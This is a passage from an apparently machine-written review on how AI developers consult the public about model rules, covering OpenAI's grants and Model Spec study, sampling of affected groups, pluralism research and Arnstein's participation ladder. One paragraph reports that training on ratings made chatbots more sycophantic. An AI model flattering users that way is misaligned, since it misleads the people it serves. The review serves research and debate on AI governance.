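A fuller test would show the people who supplied the rules unlabelled pairs of answers, one from the changed model and one from the same model without their rules. For each pair, participants would say separately which answer followed the rule and which they preferred. If the changed model followed the rule but participants preferred the other answer, the rule would need rewriting. If participants and a grader model disagreed about which answer followed the rule, the grader would need correcting.

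No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this with a model changed to follow a community's rules, though community projects may have run such checks without publishing them. The groups that wrote constitutions with CIP's software received working chatbots, but CIP only suggested side-by-side comparisons. Johnson and colleagues did not change an image generator, and they warn that people who take part in an evaluation may get no tangible benefit, such as better images.

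Some norms would need a different kind of test because they concern effects that nobody can see in a system's answers. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes asking stakeholders what matters to them, defining each concern precisely, and then deciding whether the system's outputs are enough to assess it or someone must observe the system in use. Its example is a railway operator considering an AI tool to rank job applicants. One concern is whether the tool will shift liability onto front-line workers. To find out, the operator would have to observe who is blamed when a ranking turns out to be wrong.

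## Have AI developers changed their rules in response to public input?

Testing whether a model follows a community's rule makes sense only after a developer has adopted the rule. After consulting the public, a company may leave its rules unchanged, or it may change them but not retrain a model to follow them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has described in some detail how it handles public input, but it is the only source for most of the changes it says it made.

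### Ten grants and a promise

In May 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit arm offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments with a democratic process for deciding what rules AI systems should follow, within the law (*Democratic inputs to AI*, 2023). Nearly 1,000 teams applied, and a committee of OpenAI staff and outside experts on democratic governance chose ten.

| Project | What the team tried |
|---|---|
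| Aligned | Finding guidelines for AI that people with opposing views both support |
| Case Law for AI Policy | Guiding a model with judgements about particular cases instead of principles |
| Collective Dialogues | Writing a chatbot policy through AI-assisted public discussion |
| Deliberation at Scale | Holding small video discussions with an AI facilitator |
| Democratic Fine-Tuning | Interviewing people about their values and building a moral graph |
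| Generative Social Choice | Condensing written opinions into a short list that reflects their range |
| Inclusive.AI | Comparing voting methods with groups that developers often overlook |
| Making AI Transparent and Accountable | Combining online focus groups run by AI with in-person ones run by people |
| Recursive Public | Using AI to group statements by theme over several rounds of discussion |
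| Ubuntu-AI | Paying African artists whose work helps train an image generator |

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (January 2024) reported that many teams found opinions changed often, sometimes from day to day, so the results of a single consultation could soon be out of date. Some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists viewed models' behaviour more favourably. A team in the Philippines struggled to transcribe discussions because speech recognition worked poorly in Tagalog and other local languages.

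The Collective Dialogues team included some of the researchers who later developed Chain of Alignment. Every guideline the team produced with American participants had the support of over 72 per cent of Democrats, Independents and Republicans, even on vaccines. But a few people in each session thought it was wrong to stop a chatbot from answering certain questions, whatever the reason, and strongly disagreed with the policies that majority voting produced.

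OpenAI then promised to set up a "Collective Alignment" team of researchers and engineers. The team would build a system for collecting public input and using it to shape models as well as documents, and would run pilots based on the grant teams' prototypes.

OpenAI had raised similar hopes about an earlier project, a survey it worked on with CIP in June 2023 that asked the US public which AI risks concerned them most. In *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, an article on OpenAI's forum, Andresen (2023) wrote that the resulting list would inform model tests and release criteria. The article does not name any test or release decision that the list changed.

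### What the programme took for granted

Moats and Ganguly (2025) reviewed the programme from outside OpenAI in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*. They read OpenAI's call for proposals and the ten reports, interviewed members of four teams and exchanged emails with two more. Most of the people they spoke to had enjoyed the project and said that OpenAI did not try to steer it. But many felt that OpenAI wasn't very interested in the results, and some suspected that it already had a plan.

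OpenAI invited some of the teams to collaborate further, and Moats and Ganguly believe members of at least two did so. Moats and Ganguly asked OpenAI about its plans but had no reply before publication. Because the teams could not see how OpenAI made its decisions, their suspicions are weak evidence about its motives. The review also appeared in May 2025, three months before OpenAI published its own study of public input.

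Moats and Ganguly identify six assumptions behind OpenAI's call that most of the projects shared: participation had to work on a large scale, concern one general-purpose model, follow one procedure, produce abstract principles, end in consensus and involve a representative public. They don't claim to know what each team was thinking, and several of their best counterexamples come from the teams.

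The emphasis on scale came directly from OpenAI, which wanted methods that could run online with at least 500 people, though it acknowledged that this might lose some of the benefits of meeting in person. It also sketched a possible system based on Polis, and nearly all the projects were variations on Polis. Moats and Ganguly argue that developers can involve many people and still treat them with care. In Deliberation at Scale, for example, a large sample could take part in video calls of three or four people. The AI facilitators were sometimes clumsy, but participants generally seemed to enjoy the calls and said they had learned from them.

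Ubuntu-AI shows another way to expand participation without treating everyone alike, by focusing on African artists. It designed an image generator that could trace each picture back to the artists whose work it drew on, so that they could receive credit or payment. The project dealt with who owned the training data and who profited from it, which a vote on how ChatGPT should behave would not have done.

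The emphasis on consensus has another drawback. Moats and Ganguly doubt that a principle Republicans and Democrats might agree on, such as the importance of elders' wisdom, would help a chatbot with everyday tasks. The Recursive Public team worried that looking for consensus could hide the variety of people's opinions, so it used language models to group statements by theme and display them on a map. Some of its members came from vTaiwan, a Taiwanese project that uses such statements as a starting point for in-person negotiations.

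The Case Law team used specific cases instead of general principles. In one, a user asks what to do about a guest who has outstayed their welcome. The team can vary details such as the guest's gender, the US state and the length of the stay, then ask participants to choose between a chatbot's replies. A large collection of these choices could guide a model where a principle such as fairness gives no clear answer. The team told Moats and Ganguly that developers could retrain a model using cases alone, but someone would still have to settle disagreements over the hardest ones.

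### Starting with a task

Moats and Ganguly tried a smaller form of participation, an informal focus group with teachers in Kolkata whom they found through personal contacts. The teachers asked ChatGPT to write multiple-choice quiz questions. The researchers expected them to object to Western examples, such as a grammar question about a quick brown fox. But one teacher said the fox would not be a problem, because the school tried to expose students to many scenarios and a teacher could explain anything unfamiliar.

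At the researchers' request, ChatGPT replaced the fox with a sentence about Durga Puja, a festival celebrated in Kolkata. The teachers laughed, but the researchers could not tell whether the teachers liked the new sentence or found it clumsy. The researchers doubt that a language model summarising the transcript would have noticed the ambiguity.

One teacher then raised a problem that the researchers had not anticipated. If ChatGPT wrote similar quizzes for schools across the country, students might learn to predict the questions. A rule about the quality of individual answers would miss this problem, because each quiz could be good on its own. The example explains why Moats and Ganguly want participants to discuss problems before proposing principles, but a single conversation doesn't show that small groups generally work better.

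Moats and Ganguly propose that participants use an AI system for a practical task and then discuss any problems or fears. Larger groups could vote on which experiences they recognised. A community could adapt an open model to its needs and own both the data and the finished system, or decide that it did not need AI.

These proposals could improve the feedback a company gets, but a smaller discussion does not make the company more likely to act on it. The teachers' comments did not change ChatGPT either. A community that owned its model could change it without OpenAI's permission, but would need the money and skills to run it.

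### How OpenAI compared people with its rules

OpenAI's later study, *Collective alignment* (2025), came closer to the process the company had promised. It compared public preferences with the Model Spec, OpenAI's public ruleset for its models. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part, including Mexico, South Africa, India and Kenya, with about a third in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

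Participants saw five to 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best answer, but they did not read the Spec. For each prompt, they ranked four answers and explained their ranking. One answer came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and OpenAI generated the other three to cover a realistic range of opinions. Participants also scored marking criteria that OpenAI had written and added their own.

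To find where these preferences differed from the Spec, the researchers built a "Model Spec Ranker". They gave the Spec to GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, and asked it to rank the same four answers. On average, people agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. The main disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

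OpenAI's announcement does not define "agreement". The term may mean the share of pairs of answers that a participant and the ranker put in the same order. Four answers form six pairs, and random rankings would agree on half of them on average. If a participant ranked the answers A-B-C-D and the ranker ranked them B-A-C-D, they would agree on five of the six pairs, or 83 per cent, but disagree about which answer was best. With a score of 80 per cent, the ranker could therefore still often disagree with participants about what the chatbot should say.

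The ranker is also an imperfect substitute for the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the Spec leaves room for interpretation and that the ranker's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it read the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec. Having the same model rank the answers without the Spec would help test this, but the announcement includes no such comparison.

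### From rankings to proposed rules

The researchers tried two ways of turning disagreements into changes to the Spec. In the automated version, a reasoning model read the rankings and explanations, proposed new wording, had the ranker apply it, and kept the wording if it brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them.

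The researcher sometimes noticed things that the automated process missed. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the chatbot to take account of an indirect sign of suicidal intent. The automated process was easier to expand to more people, but its results could change depending on which model ranked the proposals. A proposal could score well because its wording suited that model, even if it didn't reflect what participants meant.

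OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, which would have been a simple way to check its interpretation. It says this interpretation may not match their intent exactly. Someone who ranked a political answer highly might have liked its facts or tone without wanting a general rule that allowed more answers like it.

OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals, considering the company's safety policy, changes already under way, whether a model could apply each rule reliably, and risks that participants could not see in individual answers. They distinguished clarifications, where participants wanted what the Spec already intended, from changes of principle. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt proposed changes to rules that have more authority.

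The 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has five levels of authority. Root rules come first, and neither developers nor users can override them. Next are system rules, which OpenAI sets and can vary, followed by developers' instructions and then users' instructions. Guidelines come last, and context alone can override them. For instance, a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. Public input is therefore most likely to change the defaults that developers and users can already change.

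### What OpenAI accepted and refused

OpenAI says it adopted some proposals, deferred others and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. Two summaries, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), describe the same three outcomes. Both companies sell AI services, and their summaries rely on OpenAI's announcement, so they do not independently confirm it.

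| Proposal | Decision | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that political content for a broad audience is allowed on any political subject | Adopted | The old wording left room for interpretation |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted | It could enable individual targeting on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | It needed more research and safeguards |

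The adopted change was modest. According to OwnYourAI, the old wording already allowed general persuasive political content. The new wording refers to content for "an unspecified or broad audience" and adds that this content may be about a particular politician, party or campaign. This makes it clearer that a chatbot may write a speech supporting a named candidate. Both versions forbid exploiting the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them.

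Many participants also wanted more tailored political content. OpenAI had a good reason to hesitate, because someone who ranks one persuasive message cannot see the effect of millions, each written for a different voter. But OpenAI did not explain this risk to participants and ask them again, so it could not tell whether they disagreed with the company or simply lacked information.

The erotica decision is harder to classify. According to both summaries, many participants supported the proposal, and OwnYourAI adds that it matched what OpenAI already intended. So OpenAI agreed with the participants in principle but did not give them what they wanted at the time. The study also had people judge such answers without weighing them against other concerns, such as children's safety.

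OpenAI released the public's responses as a dataset, so other researchers can compare them with its Model Spec using a different ranker. But they can't use the dataset to check the internal review, where OpenAI staff decided which proposals to accept.

### Did the models change too?

The 2025 study does not report testing whether the adopted changes altered a model's behaviour. In August 2025 OpenAI said the changes would appear in the next release of the Spec, so it was announcing planned edits to a document. If a change only clarified an existing rule, the model may already have been following it.

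OpenAI does not claim that its models follow its Model Spec perfectly. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company usually writes the Spec with the next three months in mind, so training may lag behind it. Training can also teach a model behaviour that contradicts the Spec, and it cannot cover every situation a model will encounter. A model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation.

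OpenAI measures how well its models follow its Model Spec using a set of test scenarios called Model Spec Evals. It reports broad improvement over time, though it says a small part of this comes from judging older models by newer rules. The published chart groups results by section of the Spec. Each section combines rules and revisions from many sources, so the chart can't show whether public input affected the models' behaviour. To find out, OpenAI would need to test the changes inspired by public input separately, using the same prompts before and after training.

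OpenAI also writes in its 2026 account that many changes since the first Spec in 2024 came from public feedback, including feedback forms, published criticism and efforts to gather democratic input. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), the company said that pilot studies with about 1,000 people had informed some changes in the February 2025 version. These statements suggest that outsiders have influenced the document more than once. But the 2026 account does not trace each change to its source, so readers can't tell how many came from an organised consultation and how many from complaints about a product.

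Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to its rules, and staff from several departments, not the public, make the final decision. The most recent update listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, dated 18 August 2026, added guidance on relationships with teenagers, false premises and the limits of a model's abilities. The notes do not attribute any of these changes to a public consultation.

The Spec gives users more direct influence over their own conversations. Parents who want only medical information about their child's deafness can ask for it, and the chatbot should normally comply. A Deaf association that wants a different default answer for everyone has no place in the chain of command unless it uses the model or builds a product with it. Otherwise, it has to persuade OpenAI or another developer to adopt its view.

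### Meta and Anthropic

Meta has also consulted the public on a large scale, through its forums with Stanford. Rose (2026), who worked at Meta during the partnership, describes it in *Toward Representative AI Governance* as one of the most ambitious public engagement programmes at any private company. The partnership has since grown into a consortium in which several companies ask people around the world how to design AI. But Rose does not name a rule or model that Meta changed in response, so his account is evidence only that a consultation took place.

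Rose adds that many early efforts to include the public in AI policy were seen as "nice to have" and were easily separated from the decisions that mattered. This is a general point, and he doesn't say whether it happened at Meta. He is a former employee who favours public engagement, so he is well placed to describe the programme but is not an impartial judge of its success.

In the model card for Claude 3, a technical document published in March 2024, Anthropic said it had added one principle from the public process in its Collective Constitutional AI experiment. The principle was about being understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. This links public input to a commercial model more specifically than OpenAI's general statements do, but it is also the company's own account. The January 2026 constitution does not mention the experiment, so it is hard to tell whether the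 public's contribution still affects Claude.

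## Who should be asked, and what if they disagree?

OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank a chatbot's answers, while STELA consulted 44 people from four marginalised groups. The main disagreement is over whether it is better to ask a cross-section of everybody or the people a system is most likely to harm.

### A cross-section or the people at risk

Supporters of a representative sample argue that it treats people equally, because everyone who will live with a chatbot's rules has the same chance of being asked and the organiser can't pick people who are likely to agree. Young traces this approach to political philosophy and citizens' assemblies, where the main concern is finding a defensible way to decide on the public's behalf. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) gives the argument that voting treats people as equals and lets more of them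 live under rules they have endorsed. Their endorsement also gives the rules legitimacy, which good reasons alone can't provide. A survey of 1,000 people provides only some of that legitimacy, since the rest of the public didn't choose them as representatives.

Supporters of a purposive sample think people with more at stake should have more say. Young links this view to participatory action research, which fields such as social work and urban planning have used since at least the 1970s to move decisions towards the people a project affects most. This research relies on long partnerships with particular communities, which she concedes are hard to reproduce for a commercial system that affects countless communities at once.

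A random sample may include too few members of a small group to measure their opinions well. If Deaf signers make up 2 per cent of a population, a random sample of 1,000 people would include about 20 of them. The margin of error for signers would be about 22 percentage points either way, so the organiser could hardly tell whether half of them supported a rule or two-thirds did. To reach 200 signers this way, the organiser would have to recruit about 10,000 people.

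The signers would also barely affect the overall result. Even if 90 per cent of them objected to a rule that 90 per cent of everyone else supported, the survey would still show 88 per cent support.

A small purposive sample is much better at finding problems. Suppose one signer in ten has come across a fault in a chatbot that hearing people never notice. A group of 20 signers has an 88 per cent chance of including at least one of them, about the same as a random sample of 1,000 people. In a discussion, that person can explain the fault to the others. In the larger sample, about two people would mention it, and an analyst could easily overlook them.

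But someone has to decide who belongs in the purposive sample. Deaf signers, people who lost their hearing late in life, and hearing parents of deaf children all have a stake in how a chatbot describes deafness, and they may want different things. An organiser who recruits through a Deaf association will mostly hear from signers. A purposive sample also can't show how common an objection is.

A project can combine the two kinds of sample by having affected people identify problems and draft rules before a cross-section votes. This works best when a rule affects everybody, such as one about vaccine advice. On a question such as what to call deaf people, a majority with little to lose could still outvote deaf people.

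### Giving some people more weight

A developer could also survey a broad sample and give some people's preferences more weight. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, study a case where an AI model guesses which answers each person would prefer, and the developer can afford to check only some of the guesses with the people themselves. Their method picks the checks with the largest value of

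$$s_{ij}\times w_i\times (U_i+\varepsilon)^{\rho-1}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is how much asking person $i$ about comparison $j$ should reduce the error, and $w_i$ is the weight the developer gives that person. $U_i$ measures how accurately the training data already represent them, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. The lower $\rho$ is, the more the method favours people whom the data represent badly.

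If everyone has the same weight and $\rho$ is 1, the method maximises average accuracy. Suppose checking a hearing parent's preference reduces error by 0.10 and checking a signer's reduces it by 0.06. The developer will check only parents' preferences until none of those left would reduce error more than a signer's. Doubling the signers' weight raises the value of checking one of their preferences to 0.12, so the developer checks theirs first. In their main test of priorities, Ding and colleagues set $\rho$ to −5 and $\varepsilon$ to 0.5, so a person with a $U$ of 0.5 counts about 7.5 times as much as someone with 0.9.

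They prove that maximising the average can leave a group very badly represented even when there are enough checks to meet every group's minimum needs. Some set of weights would always fix this. In tests with synthetic people, checking a fifth of the comparisons closed 75 to 86 per cent of the gap between a model trained only on AI guesses and one trained only on correct preferences. The favoured group was a random tenth of the synthetic people, so the tests are weak evidence about real minorities. The mathematics also can't determine which group deserves extra weight.

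### Fair procedures instead of a true morality

Choosing the weights is a moral decision, and people disagree about morality. Gabriel argues that developers should not respond by trying to find the correct moral theory and program it into a machine. He doubts that any existing theory is the whole truth, because each either has implications that seem plainly wrong or leaves too much undecided.

Even if a developer did find the truth, they could not convince everyone of it. Gabriel relies here on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that reasonable people will go on disagreeing about values however much evidence and argument they share. Building one doctrine into a powerful technology would therefore impose it on people who reject it, which Gabriel regards as a form of domination. He concludes that alignment needs principles that people can accept as fair despite their different beliefs, and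 he considers three ways to find them:

- **Overlapping consensus:** People accept the same principle for different reasons. One person may oppose violence because life is sacred and another because violence causes suffering.
- **Veil of ignorance:** People ask what they would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or position in society.
- **Democratic process:** People discuss the options and vote.

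The veil of ignorance gives a reason to pay special attention to affected people. Someone who didn't know whether they would turn out to be a deaf child, a hearing parent or a person with no interest in the subject would probably want to protect the child first. Gabriel thinks people behind the veil might insist that AI bring the greatest benefit to those who are worst off. But a philosopher can carry out this thought experiment alone, so it doesn't require anyone to consult deaf people.

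Gabriel's argument itself depends on a value, that people are free and equal. Someone who thinks a religious authority should settle moral questions may not accept that a vote is fair. Agreement can also be shallow. Gabriel cites a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines that found broad support for principles such as justice and privacy, but wide disagreement about what they meant. Companies and other private bodies had written the largest share of the guidelines.

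### When a fair vote threatens someone's rights

Suppose that, after a full discussion, a large majority of a randomly chosen assembly votes that a chatbot should urge deaf couples not to have children. The procedure was fair, but the rule interferes with the couples' freedom to start a family. Gabriel accepts that AI may need limits even on practices that are widely supported within a society. He also points out that people in the past accepted serious injustices as normal and people may still do so today, so tying AI too closely to current opinion would be a mistake.

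He suggests human rights as a source of limits, since they have support in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. Negative rights, such as freedom from violence, are widely accepted but give little guidance. They wouldn't settle whether a chatbot should mention sign language or cochlear implants first. Positive rights, such as a right to health care, would give more guidance but have less support around the world. Someone would also still have to decide between competing claims, since parents who favour an implant could appeal to the child's right to health care, while Deaf signers could appeal to the child's right to a language.

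Experts can justify another kind of limit, because they may know about effects that participants can't see. OpenAI gave a similar reason for not allowing more political messages tailored to particular people. Each such limit takes a decision away from participants, and whoever interprets the limits can use them to reject an inconvenient result. STELA left out the suggestions from its legal and human rights review, but a company releasing a product would probably adopt them. The company could preserve more of the participants' authority by publishing a short list of limits before the consultation and letting participants respond to any veto.

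### How much do people disagree?

Limits on what a chatbot may do still leave many acceptable answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers people prefer with those that language models give. The researchers, most of them at Meta, commissioned a survey of 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

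Each participant saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing, and picked one of four answers to each. The researchers had chosen three of the answers to reflect different values, and the fourth was a standard answer from Meta's Llama 3.3. Most of the requests tested one of two contrasts from research on world values. The first is between traditional and religious values and secular ones. For example, if a user mentions a loss, a chatbot could offer the comfort of faith or say that healing takes time. The second is between economic and physical security and self-expression.

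The researchers gave each person a score on both contrasts, then scored 21 language models on the same requests. When answering in English, every model leaned towards secular and self-expressive values. Only 41 per cent of people scored within the models' range. The rest were more traditional, or more concerned with security, than any of the models.

Some of the spread among people is probably due to chance, because a person's two scores were based on an average of at most about 14 choices. People also chose between deliberately contrasting answers, while the models wrote their own. Neither point explains why all the models leaned the same way.

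That shared leaning also narrows the options people get when developers collect preferences. When the researchers sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, the set included a traditional one only 15 per cent of the time on average. Telling the model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60 per cent. The figure for answers that emphasised security also rose, from 30 to 53 per cent.

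Zhang and colleagues used this instruction to build a dataset called Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons, two-thirds of them not in English, by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. The annotators were a different group from the survey respondents and were less representative. All of them needed some English, and many of those over 55 needed help by video call to use the software. The researchers also selected a smaller group in each country, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but even in the US group, 41 per cent had at least started a graduate degree.

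The paper does not report training a model on Community Alignment. Its training experiments used requests from an older dataset, PRISM, and GPT-4o picked the preferred answers. In one experiment, the researchers trained a small Llama model to favour traditional values. It beat the original model in 49 per cent of comparisons when its training answers came from one model in the usual way, 56 per cent when they came from 21 models, and 81 per cent when they came from one model that had been told to vary them.

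Zhang and colleagues put the win rates with varied answers at about 70 to 90 per cent, but the rates for secular values were only 55 to 70 per cent. GPT-4o also judged the results, so the experiments show that more varied answers can teach models a value as GPT-4o interprets it, but not that people were happier with the trained models.

### Three responses to lasting disagreement

Developers can respond to lasting disagreement in three main ways.

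| Response | What the parents of a deaf baby would get | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One compromise for everybody | The answer that most groups can accept | Nobody may get the answer they wanted |
| Different behaviour for each community | A medical answer in one version, a Deaf cultural answer in another | Someone must decide which version the parents see |
| Several views in one answer | Both accounts, with the reasons for each | Someone must choose which views to include |

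The best evidence for a single compromise comes from *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers for PRISM two years earlier. Each person talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which: an ordinary Llama model, one given a description of the person, one trained on everybody's ratings, and one also adjusted to that person's own ratings. People preferred the two trained models, but adjusting to the individual added very little.

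A compromise may therefore serve people almost as well as personal versions do, though there are other explanations. The typical PRISM participant had made only 19 comparisons, between answers from the narrow range that Zhang and colleagues describe. Some people's preferences may also have changed in two years. Training on ratings made the chatbots wordier and more sycophantic (quicker to flatter and agree), so a higher rating doesn't necessarily mean a better answer.

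Training can also force a compromise that participants never agreed to. *The urban right to AI* describes an image generator trained on people's judgements of pairs of images on several criteria that a community had chosen. People could say they had no preference, but the training method needed a winner from each pair. The project treats the neutral judgements as a possible reason for more discussion.

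One alternative is to give each country its own version. *PLURAL* (2026) tests whether data based on values surveys can train models to reflect a country's values, but takes no position on whether to build one adaptable model or many national ones. Zhang and colleagues' survey suggests that national versions would miss most of the disagreement. On everyday requests, the two contrasts explained little of the difference between countries, while people within each country varied widely. Versions for smaller communities would fit better, but hearing parents of a deaf baby might reasonably belong to two. A local version could also enforce a local majority's prejudices, so it would still need the limits discussed above.

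Showing several views suits questions like the parents', where people want to understand a dispute and decide for themselves. It doesn't help when a system has to act. The food charity's algorithm could not send one donation to two pantries, and a moderation tool must either remove a comment or leave it up. Even in conversation, presenting two views as equal misleads people if the evidence strongly supports one of them. Which views to show may also depend on the audience. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) points out that a standard for judging whether answers are pluralistic may suit one population but not another, and that a range of answers may stop being pluralistic as values change.

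### How often should people be asked again?

A ruleset records what people thought when they were consulted, and AI may affect what they think later. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. In another, short conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. If people have used a chatbot for years, their approval of its rules may partly reflect its influence on them.

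Tomašev and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, built a mathematical model of people with personal AI assistants. At each step, a person's values $V$ move towards society's current norms $E$ and towards the assistant's picture of the person's values, $M$. The assistant then updates its picture. Leaving out the influence of friends and random changes, the equations are

$$V_{t+1}=V_t+\alpha(M_t-V_t)+w(E_t-V_t)$$

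$$M_{t+1}=(1-\lambda)M_t+\lambda V_t$$

The paper calls $\alpha$ "alignment strength", but it measures how strongly the assistant influences the person. The other two numbers, $w$ and $\lambda$, are how quickly the person adapts to society and how quickly the assistant learns about the person. If norms change at a steady speed, the person ends up behind them by

$$\frac{\alpha+\lambda}{\lambda w}\ \text{steps}$$

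With the paper's standard values ($\alpha$ and $\lambda$ both 0.1, $w$ 0.05), the lag is 40 steps, compared with 20 if the assistant had no influence. The assistant adds to the lag because its picture of people is always slightly out of date. If it learned five times faster, the lag would fall to 24 steps.

A fixed ruleset resembles an assistant that never learns. If $\lambda$ is 0 and norms shift once, then under the same equations the person moves only a third of the way to the new norm and stays there until someone updates the rules. People in the paper's simulations also took longer to recover from a sudden change when the assistant's influence was stronger. The danger is greatest when people keep trusting an assistant because it agrees with them.

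These results come from equations and simulations, without data from real users. The model also assumes that society's current norms serve people best, so it counts any delay in adopting them as a loss. But if a society were becoming more hostile to deaf people, a chatbot that slowed the change would do some good. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change can sometimes be a moral duty.

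The model's steps don't correspond to real time, so a developer can't use it to work out how many months should pass between consultations. The right interval depends on how fast opinion is changing. Suppose a rule starts with 85 per cent support and needs at least 75. If support falls by two points a year, the rule will last five years, but if it falls by ten points a year, the rule will last only one. A developer can't know how fast opinion is changing without asking some of the questions again.

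*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes a way to account for changes in people's values with fairly little effort. At intervals, developers put a small selection of the original questions to new participants, train models of their preferences and add the models to a pool of possible jurors. The selection has to cover the subjects on which values have changed. The original questions also can't reveal concerns that people developed later.

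A consultation could instead follow an event. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) recommends holding a new assembly on consent to data use whenever the technology or the regulations change. A chatbot's release should also prompt a consultation. Gabriel argues that principles are stable only if people still endorse them after seeing them in practice, and people who voted on a written rule may change their minds after reading the chatbot's answers under that rule.

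When an assembly is repeated, *From Clicks to Consensus* recommends choosing new members from the same groups as before, plus any newly relevant ones, so that the first assembly doesn't influence the second. But if the second group gives different answers, the organiser can't easily tell whether opinion has changed or the new members think differently. With 20 Deaf signers in each of two surveys, even a 30-point change in support could be due to chance. Inviting some of the original participants back would help, because the organiser could see which of them had changed their minds and ask why.

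## Does participation give people power or only the appearance of it?

Repeatedly consulting people gives them little say if the organiser can ignore their answers. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) made this complaint about American programmes for poor neighbourhoods, including Model Cities, where she had advised on citizen participation. She wrote that "participation without redistribution of power is an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". Her paper reproduces a French student poster that conjugates "to participate", starting with "I participate" but ending with "they profit".

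Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation has eight rungs. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials hold meetings to win people's support or correct their attitudes. The next three are informing, consultation and placation. Arnstein calls these tokenism, because people can speak and even advise but officials still decide. The top three are partnership, delegated power and citizen control. On these rungs, people can negotiate with officials, hold most of the decision-making seats or run the programme themselves.

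At a consultation in New Haven, officials presented a plan that residents had not helped to write, then asked for a show of hands on items such as a health clinic. An observer compared it to asking who favours motherhood. A vote on whether a chatbot should be respectful has the same weakness, because almost everyone would say yes.

Consultation can still change a plan. In Denver, planners thought poor residents needed consumer education because local shops overcharged them. The residents explained that the shops also gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to create credit institutions instead. But if the planners had disagreed, consultation alone would not have let the residents overrule them.

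Arnstein concedes that her ladder is a simplification, that real programmes might need 150 rungs, and that neither officials nor the poor are a single bloc. The ladder also ranks programmes by who decides, not by how good the decisions are. A more practical way to use her idea is to ask whether participants could set the agenda, refuse the system, see what happened to their input and enforce the result.

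| Project | Set the agenda? | Refuse the system? | See what happened? | Enforce the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food charity's algorithm | Partly: they set weights for factors the researchers chose | No: the charity already wanted an algorithm | Yes: they saw the models | No: dispatchers decide |
| STELA | Partly: they could name missing themes | No | Partly: the rules are public, but nobody asked them to approve the list | No |
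| Collective Constitutional AI | Partly: they could propose principles | No | Partly: Anthropic published the constitution | No |
| OpenAI's 2025 study | Slightly: they could add marking criteria | No | Partly: OpenAI explained some decisions | No |

Participants could not refuse the system or enforce the result in any of these projects. This isn't always a fault, since STELA was research with no product to refuse, and almost everyone in the food project wanted a dispatcher to make the final decision. This lack of power matters more when a company uses a consultation as evidence that the public chose its rules.

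### When taking part is work

Critics call it "participation-washing" when participation gives people only the appearance of power. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) warns AI researchers against it and distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Participation as work includes the photographers whose pictures ended up in ImageNet (a dataset of millions of images), the workers who labelled them, and anyone who has classified photos to prove they are not a robot. Much of this work happens without consent or pay, and the owners of the resulting systems profit from it.

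Sloane and colleagues describe consultation as a short project in which experts design something for a group and then move on. Participation as justice, in their view, requires a long partnership that benefits both sides, and they doubt that companies can do it well. A software company makes money by taking a product into new markets at little extra cost, while meaningful participation needs new people and a new budget in each place. A company might therefore consult carefully on the first version and expect later customers to accept the result.

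Sloane and colleagues' broad definition combines two different complaints. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, most of them at Google or DeepMind, argue in *Power to the People?* (2022) that people participate only if they know they are participating. Someone whose photo ends up in a dataset without their knowledge has a complaint about consent and perhaps payment. A paid member of a STELA focus group has no such complaint but may still object to having no influence over a model. Fair pay would not change any of the answers in the table. Sloane and colleagues don't reject short consultations, as long as organisers design them for a particular setting and ask the right people.

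Participation also can't repair a project that is harmful to begin with. Birhane and colleagues illustrate this with the Data Card Playbook, a set of activities and templates for documenting what a dataset contains. Participants have fixed roles and clear tasks, and their work can make AI systems more accurate and easier to inspect. But if someone uses the better data to target refugees, the people who documented it may have helped make the system more harmful. The playbook wasn't designed for deciding which systems should exist. To prevent that kind of harm, participants need the power to refuse, which none of the 80 projects in Delgado and colleagues' review gave them.

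### Who gets the benefit?

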